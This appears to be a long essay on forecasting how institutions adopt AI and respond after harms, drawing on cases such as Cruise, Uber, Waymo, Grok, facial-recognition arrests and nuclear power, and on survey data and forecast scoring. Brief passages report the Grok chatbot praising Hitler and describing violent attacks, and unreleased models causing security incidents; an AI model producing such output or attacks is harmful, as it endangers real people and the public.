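The warnings have evidently reached senior leaders at AI companies. Mills notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Challenger's senior managers said they would have stopped the launch if they had known what the engineers thought, but leaders who have publicly repeated their engineers' concerns could not say that. Even so, several employees told Mills that executives had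 lost touch with how serious the risks are, and some fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model in order to improve security. The delay is better evidence than the promises because it has happened. But better security also protects a company's most valuable property from theft, so a company that cared only about profit might have accepted the same delay.

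Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. It is stronger evidence that people inside both companies disagree, which makes bargaining among them a better guide to the companies' next decisions than assuming each company has a single view. The useful facts are who has to approve a release, whether anyone on the safety side can refuse, and whether the company wrote down beforehand which test results would stop it. If it didn't, worried researchers may be in Boisjoly's position of having to prove that a model will cause a disaster.

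A forecaster also has to decide whether internal use counts as deployment. Some people at the companies favour keeping the strongest models for internal use, and a forecaster who counted only public releases would record this as caution. But as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models have already caused serious security incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download.

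## How to predict what an institution will do after harm occurs

Many forecasts of AI adoption depend on how institutions respond to an accident. Optimists expect a small disaster to frighten institutions into caution before a large one happens, while pessimists expect them to apologise and carry on. Institutions have done both, sometimes in the same industry, so a forecaster needs to know which circumstances lead to each response.

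### What Covid-19 can show

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna tested the idea that AI will be easier to manage if it improves gradually. Gradual progress should let people learn from problems with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the danger is serious. Krakovna argued that governments had all three opportunities with Covid-19 and that most governments wasted them.

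They had dealt with SARS, a related disease, but failed to adapt its lessons to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

Krakovna later added that Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid "cancelling Christmas", although early lockdowns were known to work better. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

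Some commenters thought AI would be easier to handle than a pandemic. One expected the underlying causes of AI failures to stay much the same as systems become more powerful, so lessons from weak systems would still apply to strong ones. Governments took about two months to act on Covid-19, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for a problem that develops over years. Developers can also decide not to release a dangerous system, a choice nobody has with a pandemic.

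Another commenter replied that many of the failures in 2020 involved simple, familiar problems. American regulators held up testing, for example, and hospitals were slow to reuse masks even when supplies were obviously going to run out. The first commenter accepted that this weakened the point about new and old problems, but not the other two points.

Covid-19 is good evidence that governments can receive a clear warning and still not pay for cheap precautions, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do after an AI accident. AI is easier to stop than a virus in that it has manufacturers to sue and licences to revoke, but harder in that it has customers who want to keep it. Governments closed schools and shops within weeks once people were dying in large numbers, so the pandemic suggests that institutions neglect warnings and then react drastically to visible harm.

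### How much one accident should change a decision

An accident can change several terms in the decider's rule, g + bB > p × a × L. It provides evidence about p, the chance of harm. It raises a, because it attracts attention and makes people more likely to trace the next failure to its cause. It also raises L, because a decider who carries on after a warning can't plead ignorance if harm occurs again.

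If an institution bases its decision on safety, its response should depend on how much the accident reveals about the risk. Suppose a fleet of test cars kills someone after driving 3 million miles. Human drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles, so a fleet as safe as they are would have only about a 4% chance of a death by then. The regulator has good reason to think the cars are worse than human drivers. If the fleet had driven 800 million miles, human drivers would have caused about ten deaths over the same distance, and a single death would be no reason to stop. An institution that reacts equally strongly in both cases is probably responding to publicity.

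### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had left emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking at her phone. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warnings and automatic braking.

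The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

After the accident, Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months and made Volvo's safety systems available again. It sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state, but Waymo kept operating there and launched a paid service around Phoenix before the end of 2018. The accident made Uber more careful but didn't slow Waymo, its main competitor.

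### Cruise's crash and what it disclosed

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi braked but ran over her. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise didn't tell them that it had moved again. They found out from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit on the grounds that its cars weren't safe and that it had misrepresented safety information.

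Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found that Cruise had intended to show officials the full video, but connection problems sometimes prevented it (Fortune, 2024). Staff never pointed out the dragging, because they preferred to let the video "speak for itself". The company was also fixated on shifting blame to the human driver. The firm said the evidence did not establish that anyone had deliberately misled regulators (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*).

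The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report omitted GM's internal discussions. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving federal regulators a false record to influence their investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would pay $500,000 and that the employees it considered responsible had left.

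Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand the business. *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (Krisher, 2024) reports that GM also cited an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Neither reason is about safety, but Waymo had been expanding while Cruise had no driverless taxis carrying passengers.

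If Cruise had described the dragging at that first meeting, the DMV could still have suspended it for operating unsafe cars, but not for misrepresentation. Forecasters should therefore look at how a company reported its earlier, smaller failures. A regulator that has caught a company hiding one accident has less reason to believe its account of the next.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo is usually cited as a careful company, but its cars repeated several errors after it had tried to correct them. In May 2026, some of them drove into freeway construction zones in California. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

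In November three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it could show that it had fixed the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department did so partly because the measures taken after May had failed. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

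Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident, as Waymo emphasised in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV acted on a repeated warning before anyone was injured, as Krakovna wanted governments to do in early 2020. This is fairly strong evidence that safety can constrain adoption. But the officials also had a reason to protect themselves, because a death in a third incident would have been hard to excuse.

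The ban was narrow. Waymo's taxis stayed on city streets even after the company issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Such a recall can be a software update, so it doesn't mean the company has withdrawn the cars.

A response can also fail to solve the problem. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from driving past school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations that federal regulators are investigating happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A forecaster should estimate separately whether an institution will respond and whether its response will prevent the next accident.

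### Whether the safest driverless-car company won

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safer driverless car companies have been more successful. Waymo had the best safety record and led the market, while Cruise and Uber had worse records and left it. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this difference, but they leave open how Tesla will fare.

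Three companies with known outcomes can't establish much. If exactly one of the three was going to survive and safety made no difference, the safest would still have survived one time in three. Other explanations also fit. Better engineering produces both fewer crashes and a better taxi service. Waymo could move slowly because Google had supported it since 2009, whereas Uber sold its self-driving unit after the pandemic had hurt its main business. Tesla, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as aggressive, began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

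Cruise's history is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows how a safety failure can cause a commercial one. Cruise lost a permit because of a crash and a misleading account of it, and the company fell behind. But safety affected Cruise's business largely through a regulator who could stop it from operating. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the constant threat of losing a licence kept companies in check. They also list industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

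### Social media and disputed harm

The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are also a kind of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still disagree about how much harm they do, though critics blame them for many social problems. Investigators can examine a driverless taxi's sensor data after it hits someone, but when a teenager who uses a social network becomes depressed, the cause might be the network, school, family or something else. Companies have had little reason to slow down, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations.

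Transport also has more than a century of safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, so an institution that isn't blamed for a harm today could be blamed for the same kind of harm in twenty years.

Governments do sometimes act before researchers agree. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Its parliament passed the law about two decades after Facebook was founded, while experts were still arguing over the evidence. Parents could easily picture the victims, which seems to have partly made up for the uncertainty about the cause.

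Institutions would probably respond just as slowly to a chatbot that slightly worsens many people's judgement, but one that tells an identifiable patient to take a fatal dose could lead to a lawsuit within months.

### Nuclear power and an excessive response

Nuclear accidents can be traced to a specific date, place and operator, and they have led to some of the longest-lasting responses to any technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say people generally think the backlash severely limited nuclear power.

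Yet nuclear power has a very low death rate. Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and gas about 3, mostly through air pollution. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary, but adding 4,000 cancer deaths, a well-known projection for the people most exposed, would still leave the nuclear rate below 0.1.

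Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed the last three in 2023, while it was still burning coal. If the aim had been to save lives, it should have closed the coal plants first. But coal deaths are spread across millions of people who breathe slightly dirtier air, and no one can identify which of them died because of coal. Society also considers things that death rates leave out, such as evacuated towns and the chance of a worse accident, but the gap in death rates between coal and nuclear power is very large.

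Accidents explain only part of the decline of nuclear power. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Countries' responses to accidents also depended on what other energy sources they had. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, kept most of its reactors. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but began restarting them in 2015, after several years of importing expensive fuel.

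An AI accident could likewise lead to an excessive response, so someone who expects institutions to be reckless before an accident shouldn't assume they'll be reckless afterwards.

### Two failures of Grok

In its "MechaHitler" posts of 8 July 2025, the chatbot Grok also praised Hitler and described violent attacks on a real person. Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs Grok, deleted posts and stopped Grok's written replies. A few days later, xAI apologised and blamed a software change that had been active for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts.

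The response lasted only days. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, but xAI released a new version, Grok 4, on 9 July and soon restored Grok's written replies. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

Six months later, X users were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. By mid-January 2026 the company had restricted the editing of images of real people.

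The same company ran Grok both times, and nobody doubted that Grok had produced the material. After the first failure, in July 2025, the company could largely decide when to treat the episode as over. But the second failure had many identifiable victims, and existing laws against such images gave authorities a reason to intervene.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Facial recognition has led police to arrest the wrong person in more than a dozen known American cases in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. These errors have clear victims, but an individual officer often gets the blame.

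Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective and ruled that police can't arrest someone on an AI match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

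According to the lawsuit, the department's policy already treated a match as only a lead. If the detective broke that policy, his superiors can blame him and keep the software. The ruling may still make other officers more careful, because they now have reason to fear being sued personally.

Police elsewhere have made similar mistakes. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Florida officers who treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman who spent six months in jail is suing North Dakota police over another false match.

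In November 2026, British police inspectors reported that some investigators didn't know that a facial recognition match isn't evidence. They also found that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Training officers can help with the first problem but won't remove the bias from the software.

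Some police forces have gone further. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. The city kept facial recognition but agreed that police would not arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years. Milwaukee's police have stopped using the technology, though *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that cases involving its past use are still in the courts. Residents had campaigned against facial recognition, so the ban may have resulted more from local politics than from any particular false match.

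### A city chatbot that gave illegal advice

In March 2024, The Markup, a technology news site, found that New York City's chatbot for business owners was telling them to break the law. It said, for example, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot project and kept it online.

In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, said he planned to shut down the chatbot. The main evidence against it was almost two years old by then. But Mamdani hadn't approved the chatbot, so he could close it without admitting a mistake, and he could take credit for the savings. An institution may therefore reverse a decision when someone new takes charge, even if new evidence of harm hasn't changed it.

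### When a response is likely to last

The cases suggest that a lasting response is more likely when victims are visible, blame reaches whoever controls the system, an authority can act, and an acceptable substitute exists. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Case | Visible victims | Blame reached whoever controls the system | Authority able to act quickly | Acceptable substitute | Response |
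|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No public-road tests for nine months |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit suspended; taxi business closed |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban until the fault is fixed |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Permanent closure |
| Social media | Disputed | Rarely | No | Few | Little regulation for years |
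| Grok's abuse, 2025 | Few | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Pause of a few days |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restrictions within weeks |
| Florence police, 2024 | Yes | Not clearly | Only through a lawsuit | Yes | Lawsuit continues |

The authority's power to act seems to matter most. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash because the law already allowed it, whereas Australia had to pass a new law before it could keep children off social media. Before predicting a quick response, a forecaster should find out whether any authority can stop the system under existing law and has ever used that power.

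An institution may not respond to harm if it has no substitute for the technology. A hospital that switches off its sepsis alarm has nothing to replace it, whereas a city without driverless taxis still has taxi drivers. Having a substitute doesn't guarantee a response, though, since people who disliked Grok already had other chatbots.

How long a response lasts also depends on who has to act to end it. Waymo has to prove that it has corrected the fault before it can return to California's freeways, so the ban continues if nobody does anything. The company that paused Grok, by contrast, could end the pause whenever it liked. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators strengthened the automatic limits on share trading. This response is also durable because the limits work even if nobody remembers the crash.

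Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially when the person rating them already knows how they ended. A fairer test would be to rate new accidents on the day they happen, then check a year later how the institutions responded.

### Why famous accidents are a biased sample

Accidents become well known because someone could prove the harm and get attention. Osorio could show that he wasn't at the bank, but another innocent person might have no alibi and plead guilty, and that case would never appear in a list of AI failures.

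Suppose an AI system causes 100 serious errors, 10 become public, and 5 of those lead to lasting changes. Someone who studies only news reports would conclude that half of all serious errors lead to lasting changes. If the hidden errors change nothing, the true figure is 5%. News reports can also understate how often institutions respond, because an institution that quietly fixes or drops a bad system may never appear in them.

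Forecasters will get a better estimate by counting responses across a whole set of records that institutions have to keep, whether or not an error attracts attention, than by starting from the accidents everyone remembers. For example, American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars, and some hospitals log every false alarm. Such reports can be false, as the case of Cruise shows, but they are still a better starting point.

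## How to put the forecast together and score it

The first step is to define exactly what the forecast is about. Two forecasters can agree about everything a minister stands to gain or lose and still give very different probabilities because they mean different things by "adoption".

### Four levels of use

A forecast can predict official approval of a system, occasional use, daily use, or reliance on it without human review. The employee figures below come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a regular poll of American workers.

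| Level | What would count at a welfare agency | US employees, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official approval | Managers allow staff to use the system | 49% say their organisation has integrated AI |
| Occasional use | Staff sometimes ask it about a claim | 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year |
| Daily use | Staff use it every working day | 16% |
| Reliance without human review | Its decisions take effect before an official checks them | No figure |

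So "half of American workers use AI" and "a sixth of American workers use AI" can both be true. Daily use also varies widely by industry: 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

The levels don't always come in this order. More employees use AI than say their organisation has integrated it, so some evidently use it on their own. The Atlanta hospital staff, for example, consulted AI tools their hospital hadn't endorsed. A forecaster who assumes that use needs approval will underestimate the chance of occasional use.

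### Why surveys of businesses disagree

The spread is even wider for businesses. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures that put AI use at 25.0% of US business establishments. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly.

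These surveys draw on different samples. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses, in which a corner shop counts as much as a bank. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments figure comes from customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, and they may be keener on new software than other businesses.

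The measured adoption rate also depends on whether you count businesses or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey from the same months in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work.

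None of these figures measures how much people use AI. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. This is a good objection for consequential tasks. A judge who asks a chatbot once a week how long to sentence a defendant spends almost no time on it, but the answers could affect fifty defendants a year. A forecaster interested in harm should count the decisions AI influences where possible, and use hours only as a rough substitute.

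### Doctors and civil servants

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 doctors in January and February. They used AI for an average of 2.3 purposes, mostly for documents and summaries. Nearly 40% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024.

The safety-led account roughly predicts this order, with paperwork first and medical questions later, but so does the incentive-led account, because paperwork takes up much of doctors' time. By November, many doctors in a survey reported by Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, were using AI to make clinical decisions even though they worried about its accuracy.

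AI use is more common in health care than among US businesses overall. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the Census Bureau's figures for health care and social assistance. The share of these businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, while the share for all US businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. A forecast that medicine would lag because it is dangerous would have been wrong on this measure. But a clinic that uses AI only to answer emails about appointments counts as a user, so the figures don't show that clinics are handing diagnosis over to AI.

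Evidence on civil servants is thinner. In 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A year later, only 32% of all American employees told Gallup that they used it that often. Government isn't among Gallup's three leading industries, so the gap is more likely due to the survey than to unusual keenness among government employees. The survey may have reached keener people than average or asked a different question, so 51% is a poor starting point for a forecast about benefit clerks.

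### How to word the question

Even a precise forecast can fail if its data source changes. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the share of businesses with at least 250 employees that said they used AI was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. Much of that jump must have come from the new wording. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI".

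Sources can also disagree about a single survey. TechTarget reported that the American Medical Association had polled 2,051 doctors in 2026 and found that 72% used AI, whereas the association's own report gives 1,692 doctors and over 80%. A forecast that at least three quarters of doctors would be using AI would be right according to the association's report but wrong according to TechTarget. A forecaster should therefore name the publication that will settle the question, copy its wording, and decide in advance what to do if the wording changes.

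However, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasters often get a clear question by choosing a narrow one. Their example is the forecasting site Metaculus, which defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions. Forecasters there gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but an exam result doesn't show whether AI can replace a professional. Similarly, anyone can check whether an agency has signed an AI contract, but the contract doesn't show who decides the claims.

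### The procedure

1. Choose the level of use, the deadline and the source that will settle the question.
2. Decide whether the forecast is about one institution, the typical one or the boldest.
3. Name the decider, and anyone else who can block the system.
4. Write down what each of them expects to gain and lose.
5. Find out how often similar institutions have adopted similar systems. This is the base rate.
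6. Adjust the base rate for what is unusual about this case.
7. Record the probability, the reasons for it and what would count against them.

The second step can matter more than all the others. Suppose that each of 50 state agencies has a 10% chance of adopting a system, and that they decide independently. Any given agency will probably not adopt it, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. Real agencies copy one another and react to the same scandals, so the true figure would be lower, though probably still far above 10%. The AI Futures Project's argument about the boldest adopters and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion could both be right in this case.

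### An invented example

A welfare agency is considering an AI agent, which is software that carries out a series of steps on its own. Will the agency let it decide claims within two years?

The forecaster defines success as the agent approving or refusing real claims before any official has reviewed them, according to the agency's published rules. A trial in which officials check every decision doesn't count. If officials approve hundreds of recommendations an hour, the forecaster still counts that as review, because it will qualify under the rules. The forecaster separately predicts how long officials will spend on each claim.

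The minister makes the decision, and she faces an election in 18 months. She can announce savings before then. Similar agencies have begun to use such agents, so she wouldn't be alone if hers failed. The claims officers' union is campaigning against the plan. Wrong refusals would affect thousands of separate people, many of whom wouldn't know software had made the decision, so she probably expects little blame for them before the election. If the law requires a human to decide each claim, the legislature also has to agree, and the forecaster should look for a base rate among agencies that faced the same obstacle.

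Suppose 20 comparable agencies considered similar automation and four of them let it decide claims within two years. The base rate is then 20%. The list must include agencies that rejected the idea, which are hard to find because refusals rarely make the news.

The forecaster next converts the 20% into odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplies by a factor for each unusual feature:

- 2 for visible savings before an election
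- 1.5 for similar agencies adopting
- 0.5 for organised opposition

The resulting odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.375. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%. Multiplying probabilities directly wouldn't work, because doubling a 60% chance would give 120%.

Each factor is the share of adopting agencies that had a feature divided by the share of refusing agencies that had it. If 60% of the adopters could show savings before an election but 30% of the refusers could, the factor is 2. With only 20 past cases, these shares will be rough, and most forecasters will have to rely partly on judgement.

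### When the factors overlap

Multiplying the factors assumes that each adds new information, but these may overlap. Other agencies may be adopting because their ministers also want savings before an election, in which case the factor of 1.5 counts some of that pressure twice. If it adds nothing beyond the factor of 2, the forecaster should leave it out, and the probability falls back to 20%. If it adds a little, replacing 1.5 with 1.2 gives 23%.

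The savings and the opposition may also overlap. If the savings come from cutting jobs, the union will fight hardest where the savings are largest. A forecaster can check this by looking at how past cases with both features turned out. If there are too few such cases, moving the factors towards 1 is safer.

The base rate deserves at least as much work as the factors, because choosing the wrong group of past cases can distort the forecast more than misjudging the minister. With the original factors, a base rate of 10% would give a forecast of 14%, and one of 40% would give 50%.

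The 27% is only the chance that the agency starts using the agent. To forecast whether it will still be using the agent in five years, the forecaster also needs the chance of a serious failure and the chance that such a failure leads to a lasting response. The chance of a lasting response depends partly on whether any authority has the power to stop the system.

### Scoring the forecast

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting adoption as 1 and refusal as 0. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Take a second forecaster who thought about safety alone and said 10%:

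| Forecast | Score if the agency adopts | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, from incentives | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 20%, the base rate alone | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10%, on safety grounds alone | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If the agency adopts, the incentive forecaster scores better. But one case proves little, because both forecasters thought adoption unlikely and neither ruled it out. If the agency refuses, the forecaster who said 10% scores better, even if 27% was the true chance.

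It takes many cases to tell skill from luck. If agencies like this one really adopt 27% of the time, the forecaster who says 27% will score better than the other by only about 0.03 on average. Luck typically shifts the gap in any one case by about five times as much. It would take roughly a hundred independent cases for the average lead to be about twice the gap that luck alone would typically produce. A hundred agencies may not provide that many independent cases, because a single scandal or court ruling can affect many agencies at once.

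The forecasters also started from different probabilities, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the value of studying incentives. It is fairer to compare each forecaster's score with the score the base rate alone would have earned. If the adjusted forecasts don't score better over many cases, the analysis of ministers and unions hasn't improved them.

### Adoption forecasts that researchers have scored

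Businesses have made the best-documented forecasts of AI adoption. The Census Bureau asks them whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months, so researchers can compare each prediction with what happened. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels made this comparison for 2023 to 2026. At first, adoption was slower than businesses expected. It was then briefly faster, and more recently it has been close to what they expected.

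Businesses at first greatly overestimated how fast AI use would grow, but their later forecasts were more accurate. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Late in 2025, slightly more than a fifth expected to be using AI in six months, and the actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was a little above 21%.

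According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the predictions were within 2 percentage points on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Someone who always predicted no change would also have been within 2 points on average, because the share of businesses using AI rose by only about 1.6 points every six months. The economist Goldschlag calculates that it went from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the Census Bureau's old question.

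Businesses' predictions have been more useful since adoption sped up. Lichtenberg reports that actual use is now 2.3 points above what businesses predicted six months ago. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use no higher than about 20% in early May, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 5 points. Businesses now expect the share to reach 28.2% within six months. Researchers can score that forecast next spring, if the "Super Intelligence" wording doesn't confuse respondents.

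Highfill and Samuels also compared the motives that early adopters gave in a 2019 survey with what later happened to output, inputs and productivity in their industries. Some of the hoped-for changes occurred, but often there was no clear link between motives and outcomes. Data on whole industries may be too coarse to show what individual companies achieved. Still, a company's statement that it is buying AI to cut labour costs is weak evidence that those costs will fall.

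The AI Futures Project has scored one of its own predictions about government. Its scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the Department of Defense would sign large contracts with AI laboratories in late 2026. The department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the middle of 2025, more than a year earlier than predicted. This supports the group's view that the military moves fast, but the group chose the example itself, and a contract shows only official approval.

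Forecasts of what AI can do have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, underestimated it even more. A forecaster who expects an agency to wait until the software is good enough should therefore allow for this happening sooner than expected.

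None of these results shows whether the safety-led or the incentive-led account predicts better. The business surveys cover any use of AI, most of it probably harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks, but they give no deadline or threshold and say they didn't try to attach probabilities to their views. Before anyone could compare the accounts, supporters of each would have to give probabilities for the same named institutions and the same consequential tasks.

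### Explaining any decision afterwards

A forecaster can always find a hidden motive after a decision, just as one can be found whether a politician follows the polls or defies them. If the minister approves the AI agent, the forecaster can say she wanted savings to announce, and if she refuses, that she feared blame.

The political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made this criticism of a whole field in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). Rational choice theory explains politics by assuming that people choose the best means to their goals. Green and Shapiro examined its best-known applications, including voting, collective action and legislatures, and concluded that it had taught political scientists very little about how politics works. They argued that researchers often built models to fit already known facts, relied on motives that nobody could observe, and looked mainly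 for cases that agreed with the model. When a model failed, researchers sometimes declared that the theory didn't apply to that area.

Their most famous example is voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a self-interested person should stay at home, but millions of people vote. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook dealt with this by adding the satisfaction of doing one's duty to the voter's calculation. That satisfaction may well be why people vote, but if the only evidence for it is that they turned up, the theory would fit any turnout.

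Defenders of rational choice theory replied that it predicts changes better than totals. It can't easily explain why so many people vote, but it predicts that more will vote if voting becomes easier or the result looks close, and researchers have generally found both. Dennis Chong, in *Rational Choice Theory's Mysterious Rivals* (1995), objected that Green and Shapiro hadn't shown that any other theory did better. Morris Fiorina, who studies American elections, has suggested using such models where the stakes are high and few people are involved, because careful calculation isn't worth the trouble when one's choice makes no difference. Green and Shapiro object to limits of this kind, and their objection is strongest when researchers set the limits only after the theory has failed.

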